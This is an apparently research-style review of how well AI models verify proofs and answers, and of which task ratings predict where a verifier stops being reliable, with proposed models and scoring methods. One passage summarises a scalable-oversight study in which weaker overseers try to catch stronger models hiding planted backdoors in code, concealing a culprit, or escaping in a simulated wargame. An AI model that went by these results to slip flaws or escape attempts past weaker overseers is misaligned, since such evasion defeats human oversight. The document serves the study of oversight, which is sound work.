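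The five models could hardly solve such problems either, and at most 3.8% of their solutions were fully correct. But the test may have understated their ability to verify proofs. The correct solutions came from a website where people post solutions, while the wrong ones came from models. A verifier might reject a terse human proof as incomplete and accept a model's proof because it spells out more steps, even if it could spot the errors when both proofs were written in the same style.

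A year later, small open models did far better on olympiad proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models, using proofs that models had written and human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The smaller models failed mainly by accepting flawed proofs. On average, their rate of accepting flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. We would expect the opposite pattern if the models checked by solving the problem again and comparing answers, but a proof has no short final answer to compare. Naik and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, commonly failed in two ways. It either repeated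 the flawed argument and approved it, or filled a gap with its own argument and didn't count the gap as an error.

The prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict prompt that asked for step-by-step grading made models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues therefore developed a method that combines prompts. It asks a model for 12 verdicts, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, better than either frontier model with a single prompt. The comparison didn't use the 12-verdict method on the frontier models, so they may still have an advantage.

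University mathematics is harder to check. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested verifiers on 888 expert-graded proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. They also had the models write proofs of their own:

| Model | Own undergraduate proofs correct | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 65% | 79% | 73% | 76% |
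| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54% | 78% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 94% | 49% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 96% | 38% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 21% | 95% | 39% | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many undergraduate results as gpt-oss-120B but was no better at judging proofs. An operator who picked Opus as the verifier because it solves more problems would pay more and get no better verification on this test. Kong and colleagues report the same two verification rates for gpt-oss-120B and another model, which might be a copying error. But Opus and gpt-oss-120B also score about the same when a rejection counts only if the verifier's reasons are sound.

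These figures are lower than an operator should expect on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a model with 35 billion parameters had given inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy for it to judge. Opus's rates also suggest leniency as much as inability, and a stricter prompt might raise both its detection rate and its rate of false rejections. Verifiers correctly rejected some proofs without giving sound reasons, and detection fell by an average of 12.3 points when Kong and colleagues also required those reasons.

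### Rejecting good work or accepting bad work

Recent models still follow the earlier pattern on questions with a single right answer. In *Trust but Verify*, verifiers questioned Gemini 3.1 Pro about its answers. The answers that passed without revision were 97.3% accurate with either of two verifiers, but the weaker one, Gemini Flash-Lite, passed only 57% of answers, while GPT-5.5-pro passed 75%. By a rough calculation from the reported accuracies, Flash-Lite passed about 59% of correct answers and GPT-5.5-pro about 78%, while both stopped a little over 70% of wrong ones. Fewer than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were wrong, so the rates for wrong answers are based on few cases.

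A weak verifier can lose the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when the questions get much harder. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) paired Claude Sonnet as the solver with the smaller Claude Haiku as the verifier. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, Haiku rarely accepted a wrong answer without changes. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. Haiku therefore stops being a reliable verifier for this solver at a difficulty somewhere between the two sets. A GPT model paired with a Gemini model still did better than chance on the harder set. Lu and colleagues' results would suggest this, but the two pairs also differ in ability.

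Verifiers that write a program to check the work tend to reject too many valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. The programs probably reject valid solutions because the model writing them has to anticipate every acceptable way of doing the task. The problem was much worse for code and for tasks that change the state of a system than for checking which tools an agent had called. On the state-changing tasks, the programs accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions.

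### When a second check helps

Asking the same verifier again helps only if it sometimes catches the error. Suppose an operator accepts a proof only after eight favourable verdicts, as Kong and colleagues do with a verifier they trained. If each check has an independent 50% chance of missing the error, only one flawed proof in 256 gets through. But if the verifier always accepts half of the flawed proofs and always rejects the rest, half still get through, even though its detection rate on a single check is also 50%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats the chance of a false acceptance as a property of each wrong answer, and recommends measuring it on the solver's own errors.

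Errors that researchers plant can be much easier to catch than errors that a model writes. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on fake academic references. Two open models caught 87–94% of the fakes made by altering an entry, but only 72–73% of those that GPT-5.1 had written. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of its own fakes, but there were only 90 of these, so its slightly lower score could be due to chance.

A verifier from another developer may catch errors that the original one always misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking agents' work against a list of requirements. On average, the models' mistakes overlapped by 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. If overlap means the share of two verifiers' combined mistakes that both make, two verifiers that each misjudge 20% of items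 independently would have an overlap of 11% by chance. The models therefore probably share some weaknesses, but most of their mistakes differ.

A weak verifier can also do better with a narrower question. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* has a model list possible errors in a solution and then judge each one separately. gpt-oss-120B had an AUC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors, where guessing gives 0.5. The model recognises real errors much better than its verdicts on whole solutions suggest, but this helps only if the real error is on the list.

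## How well each rating predicts the failure point

A verifier's failure point is the rating level beyond which it no longer meets a stated standard, such as accepting 80% of correct answers. A verifier can have different failure points for correct and wrong answers, and a rating may predict only one of them. The main studies of verifiers directly test how well an item's difficulty for models predicts failure. They test the weakest model that succeeds only loosely, and they don't test solve time.

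### Solve time

A direct test of how well solve time predicts the failure point would need human solve times and verdicts scored for correctness on the same tasks. The 15-verifier study by Zhou and colleagues has the scored verdicts but no human times. OpenAI's GDPval has human times for 220 professional tasks, but nobody established whether the reviewers' verdicts were correct.

Solve time could predict a verifier's acceptance rate indirectly, because longer tasks tend to be harder for models and verifiers reject more correct answers on harder tasks. Both relationships are loose, so the indirect one is much weaker. If solve time correlated at 0.5 with difficulty, difficulty correlated at 0.5 with acceptance rate, and time mattered in no other way, solve time and acceptance rate would correlate at only 0.25. A correlation of about 0.5 between solve time and difficulty may be realistic for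 tasks of one kind. Bao and colleagues compared difficulty labels derived from people with the error rates of eight models on competition mathematics, and found correlations of 0.35 on one set of problems and 0.54 on another. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with time for software tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

Solve time might predict missed errors better. A three-hour job usually produces more material to check than a 20-minute one, and a mistake can be anywhere in it. This is only a guess, and sudoku is a counterexample because a puzzle that takes a long time to solve can be quick to check.

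For human verifiers, there is some evidence on expected difficulty, which is related to solve time. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people to judge models' answers to questions of varying difficulty. People often overlooked errors on difficult questions, and even on easy ones the models made mistakes that people could not be relied on to spot. On that evidence, there was no difficulty at which human verifiers went from reliable to unreliable. The models in the study are several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to how often people would miss a current model's mistakes.

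### Item difficulty

The direct evidence on difficulty comes from *Variation in Verification*, which used average pass rates rather than fitted difficulties. Harder problems mainly made verifiers reject more correct answers. Most verifiers therefore have a failure point on the difficulty scale for correct answers but not for wrong ones, though models that reason at length may be an exception. A verifier that catches about half of a solver's errors on both easy and hard problems won't reach a 90% standard if given easier problems.

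Even for correct answers, the failure point is an average across problems. Zhou and colleagues found that acceptance rates varied more from problem to problem among hard problems than among easy ones. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers on average might accept nearly all of them for some problems and almost none for others. The rating would identify the group of problems where the verifier starts to fail, but not which problems in that group it fails on.

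The same 15 models were used to measure difficulty and as verifiers. This gives difficulty an unfair advantage as a predictor, because a verifier's own failure to solve a problem raises the problem's measured difficulty. With 15 models, the advantage is probably small. Bao and colleagues avoid this kind of overlap by leaving out the model under study when they calculate difficulty.

An operator with a new problem has no answer key, so they can't calculate a pass rate. Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis with a difficulty estimate that needs no key, and the main trends held. The length of a single model's solution also gives a rough indication of difficulty. In Bao and colleagues' tests, it correlated at 0.49 and 0.57 with the other models' error rates on the two sets of problems. Correlations of this size are enough to sort problems into broad bands, but not to tell which side of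 a failure point a particular problem is on.

Lu and colleagues report that verifiers were generally more accurate on benchmarks that models solved more often. This seems to support difficulty as a predictor, but a verifier that approves every answer would also have high accuracy on an easy benchmark, because most of the answers are correct.

### The weakest solver

If the weakest model that can solve a task predicted how capable a verifier must be, models ranked below it would fail to verify solutions and models ranked at or above it would do well. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this by asking whether AI judges can grade responses to questions they can't answer themselves.

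Six models answered 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and 160 new questions about business and finance. Three analysts, who had a human-written answer to each question, labelled each of the 1,200 responses. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then graded each remaining response five times, and the majority grade counted as that model's verdict.

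The results are given as kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when a judge agrees with the analysts no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. These are the values for four of the judges:

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no key | Questions it answered wrongly, no key | Questions it answered wrongly, with a correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
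| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong. Yi was the exception, but it judged poorly even on questions it could answer.

Part of the drop may occur because kappa depends on the share of responses that are correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.60 if half the answers are correct, but 0.28 if only a tenth are. When GPT-4o gets a question wrong, other models probably do too, so the second column is likely to contain a smaller share of correct responses than the first. This difference may also explain why GPT-4o's kappa over all the questions was 0.48, higher than in either group separately.

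Two other results suggest that the drop is mostly real. The judges agreed well with the analysts on the same questions when given a correct answer key, so the questions weren't impossible to grade. And when GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and a wrong response, with its own answer as a reference, its kappa fell from 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.16 on those it hadn't. Every pair contains one correct response, so the share of correct responses can't explain this fall. If the correct response came first in half the pairs, these kappas mean that GPT-4o chose correctly about 93% and 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Its own wrong answers may have misled it, though, so the drop might be smaller for a judge with no reference.

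Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weaker judge will give a poorer signal as the gap between it and the model it judges widens. That goes a little beyond their test, which sorted questions by whether each judge answered them correctly in a single attempt rather than by a ranked list of solvers. A model can get a question right or wrong by luck, which makes the two groups of questions look more alike than they are. The responses to each question also included the judge's own, and when the judge had failed the question, it was especially likely to accept its own wrong answer.

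For questions with a definite answer, a verifier ranked below the weakest solver is unlikely to judge well unless it has an answer key. With a key, the ranking matters far less. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written answers agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written answers. The rule is less reliable for proofs, where gpt-oss-120B judged university mathematics about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 despite writing far fewer correct proofs.

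The rule is also unreliable in the other direction, because a verifier that can do a task may still approve wrong work. In Lu and colleagues' tests, larger models consistently rejected fewer correct answers but often accepted more wrong ones. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked AI-written feedback on 366 buggy Python programs. Most approved nearly all of the feedback, right or wrong, and a high Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) didn't predict a high error-detection rate. A good ranking of models by how well they solve tasks can therefore be a poor ranking of how well they detect errors.

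Krumdick and colleagues' published *No Free Labels* dataset might also allow a first test of whether AI judges make more mistakes on responses that people took longer to review. It has a "time" column next to each analyst's verdict, and the test would be possible if this column records how long the analyst took to grade the response. The analysts had an answer key, however, so the test would only cover grading with a key.

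### The gap between verifier and solver

None of the three ratings depends on who wrote the answer being checked. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) relate an overseer's success to the difference in general ability between it and the model it oversees. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A gap of 400 points means the stronger model should win about ten out of eleven comparisons.

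They had models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. At a 400-point gap, the estimated chance that the overseer succeeds is:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
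| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. All four success rates are estimates from straight lines fitted to the models' results, not direct observations, and they assume the best number of intermediate overseers.

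The overseen models were also trying to win, whereas most solvers' mistakes are unintentional, so the figures don't estimate how often a weak verifier misses ordinary errors. They do give a reason to include the gap between verifier and solver in any test of the ratings, because a rating based only on the task would give the same prediction at every gap.

### A head-to-head test

Comparing the ratings properly would require all three for the same tasks, along with many verdicts on answers to those tasks. METR's suite would be a good place to start because it has human times for 228 tasks and repeated attempts by 26 AI models, which are enough to calculate all three ratings. It mainly lacks the verdicts. Someone with access to the models' submissions could show them to a range of verifiers, without METR's tests, and compare the verdicts with the test results. Ideally, METR would replace the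 29% of human times that are estimates with measured times. It would also check the tests by hand, because a test that rejects correct work would make a good verifier look too lenient.

Each task needs both correct and wrong answers, preferably from the same solvers. This is difficult because, in METR's data, a model's attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. The correct answers to a given task will therefore mostly come from strong solvers and the wrong ones from weak solvers, so a verifier could score well by recognising the stronger solver's style. Running more attempts on tasks where a solver has mixed results would help. People could also plant realistic errors in correct answers, although these may be easier to catch than a model's own errors.

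The verifiers shouldn't be among the models used to calculate difficulty or find the weakest solver. When no model solves a task, verifiers have no correct answers to accept unless people write some, so without those the task can only show how well verifiers detect errors.

*Modelling the two kinds of error*

The analysis should treat acceptance and detection separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this when it corrects scores awarded by AI judges, with an extension that lets the two rates differ between groups of answers. For predicting failure, a simple version would be

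$$\ln\frac{A}{1-A} = \alpha_v - \beta r$$

$$\ln\frac{D}{1-D} = \gamma_v - \delta r - \lambda s - \mu m$$

Here $A$ is the chance that verifier $v$ accepts a correct answer, $D$ is the chance that it rejects a wrong one, and $r$ is the task's rating. The solver's ability is $s$, and $m$ measures how similar the solver and the verifier are, for example by comparing their solutions to the same problems, as Lu and colleagues did. The constants $\alpha_v$ and $\gamma_v$ differ between verifiers, and the slopes $\beta$, $\delta$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are shared. Researchers would first fit both equations with the rating alone, once for each of the three ratings, and then add $s$ and $m$ to the second. They should try adding them to the first too, since verifiers are also slightly more likely to accept a correct answer when it comes from a strong solver.

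The relationship between a rating and the failure point need not be a straight line. Solve time in particular would need a curve that can go flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest fitting one curve for all the verifiers, because their shared curve for time horizons improved on a straight line. METR's earlier flexible curves did not, probably because METR fitted a separate one for each AI model. The weakest solver is a rank, so it should be treated as a set of categories, including one for tasks that no model solved.

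*Scoring the predictions*

Log loss on tasks left out of the fit is a fair way to score each rating. The log loss of one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The baseline to beat ignores the ratings and always predicts each verifier's average rate.

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers overall. Predicting 80% every time gives an average log loss of about 0.50. If a rating separates the easier half of the tasks, where the verifier accepts 95%, from the harder half, where it accepts 65%, the loss falls to about 0.42. A rating unrelated to the verdicts would leave the loss at about 0.50 or raise it slightly by fitting noise.

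Researchers should test a rating by leaving out whole task families at a time, as Nguyen and Fithian did. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so they provide far fewer than 228 independent tests.

Solver strength will probably improve predictions of which errors a verifier misses more than any of the three ratings will. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of a weak solver's errors and 17% of a strong one's. If each solver contributes half of the wrong answers, predicting the same catch probability for all of them gives a log loss of about 0.68, and using each solver's own catch rate lowers it to 0.54. The gain would be smaller in a typical mix of solvers, because these two were far apart in strength. But if solver strength improves predictions for wrong answers and the task ratings hardly do, an operator should choose verifiers for particular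 solvers first and for particular tasks second.

### From a fitted curve to a failure point

The failure point is the rating at which the fitted curve crosses the standard. For correct answers and a standard $\tau$, it is

$$r^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\alpha_v - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

For example, an invented verifier has $\alpha_v = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, with item difficulty as the rating and a standard of accepting 80% of correct answers. The logarithm, $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, is about 1.39, so the failure point is a difficulty of about 0.14. The verifier meets the standard on Task B from the earlier example (difficulty −1), where it accepts 91% of correct answers, but fails on Task C (difficulty 1), where it accepts 67%.

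To estimate the uncertainty in the failure point, researchers can draw task families at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original data. They then refit the curve, recalculate the failure point and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the uncertainty band. If the band ran from −0.4 to 0.6, a cautious operator would use the verifier only on tasks rated below −0.4. The ratings are uncertain too, so each repetition should also draw new values for them. This matters most for solve time, because estimated times are so noisy that a task rated at 30 minutes could easily take longer than a failure point of one hour.

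The band covers only uncertainty about the verifier's average rate at each level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that acceptance varies a lot among hard problems, which suggests that the verifier won't do well on some tasks below the band.

When the curve is nearly flat, the failure point becomes almost meaningless. Suppose the same verifier's error detection follows the second equation with $\gamma_v = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$, leaving similarity aside. With the same 80% standard, tasks with difficulties between −3 and 3 give these results:

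| Solver's ability | Errors caught on the easiest tasks | Errors caught on the hardest tasks | Failure point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 86% | None in this range |
| 0.5 | 84% | 79% | About 2.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 70% | Fails on every task |

The failure point of 2.3 in the middle row is less precise than it looks, because it would be 1.1 if the true slope were 0.1 and 5.7 if it were 0.02. Some of the repeated fits might even slope the other way, with the verifier doing better on harder tasks. In that case, researchers should report the share of fits that have no failure point in the range, because a band calculated from the rest would be too narrow. For a verifier like this one, a failure point given in terms of the solver's ability is more useful. At a difficulty of 0, the verifier drops below 80% when the solver's ability passes about 0.6.

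### When solvers improve

The table also shows why a failure point goes out of date. The verifier and the tasks are the same in every row, but when the solver improves by one unit, the verifier goes from meeting the standard everywhere to meeting it nowhere. An operator who switches to a stronger solver and keeps the old failure point may not notice that the verifier now falls short, because the new solver makes fewer errors and overall results could still improve.

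Item difficulty and the weakest solver change with the models tested, so these ratings go out of date sooner than solve times. Even the order in which they rank tasks may change, as it did for one of the problem sets that Bao and colleagues ranked with two groups of models. The curve that connects solve times to verifier errors also goes out of date sooner than the solve times themselves, because it was fitted to the mistakes of older solvers.

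To know when to refit, the operator can have experts check a random sample of the new solver's answers, which must include answers the verifier accepted because those contain the missed errors. In the example, if a new solver lowers detection from 88% to 73%, the verifier would reject about 37 of 50 wrong answers instead of 44, which is usually a large enough drop to notice. Finding 50 wrong answers can be difficult, because experts have to check about 1,000 answers if the new solver is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 125 if it is wrong 40% of the time.

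A full refit may not be necessary each time. AICET used human-checked verdicts to correct the judges' biases with a regression. Even with the smallest amount of human-checked data, this beat every way of combining the judges' votes, and it did much better with more. An operator might likewise keep the slopes from the original study and re-estimate only the new solver's effect on error detection. This works as long as the new solver's errors are harder to catch by about the same amount on every kind of task. If they are much harder to catch on long tasks, for example, the slopes have changed too, and the old ones would misplace the failure point.
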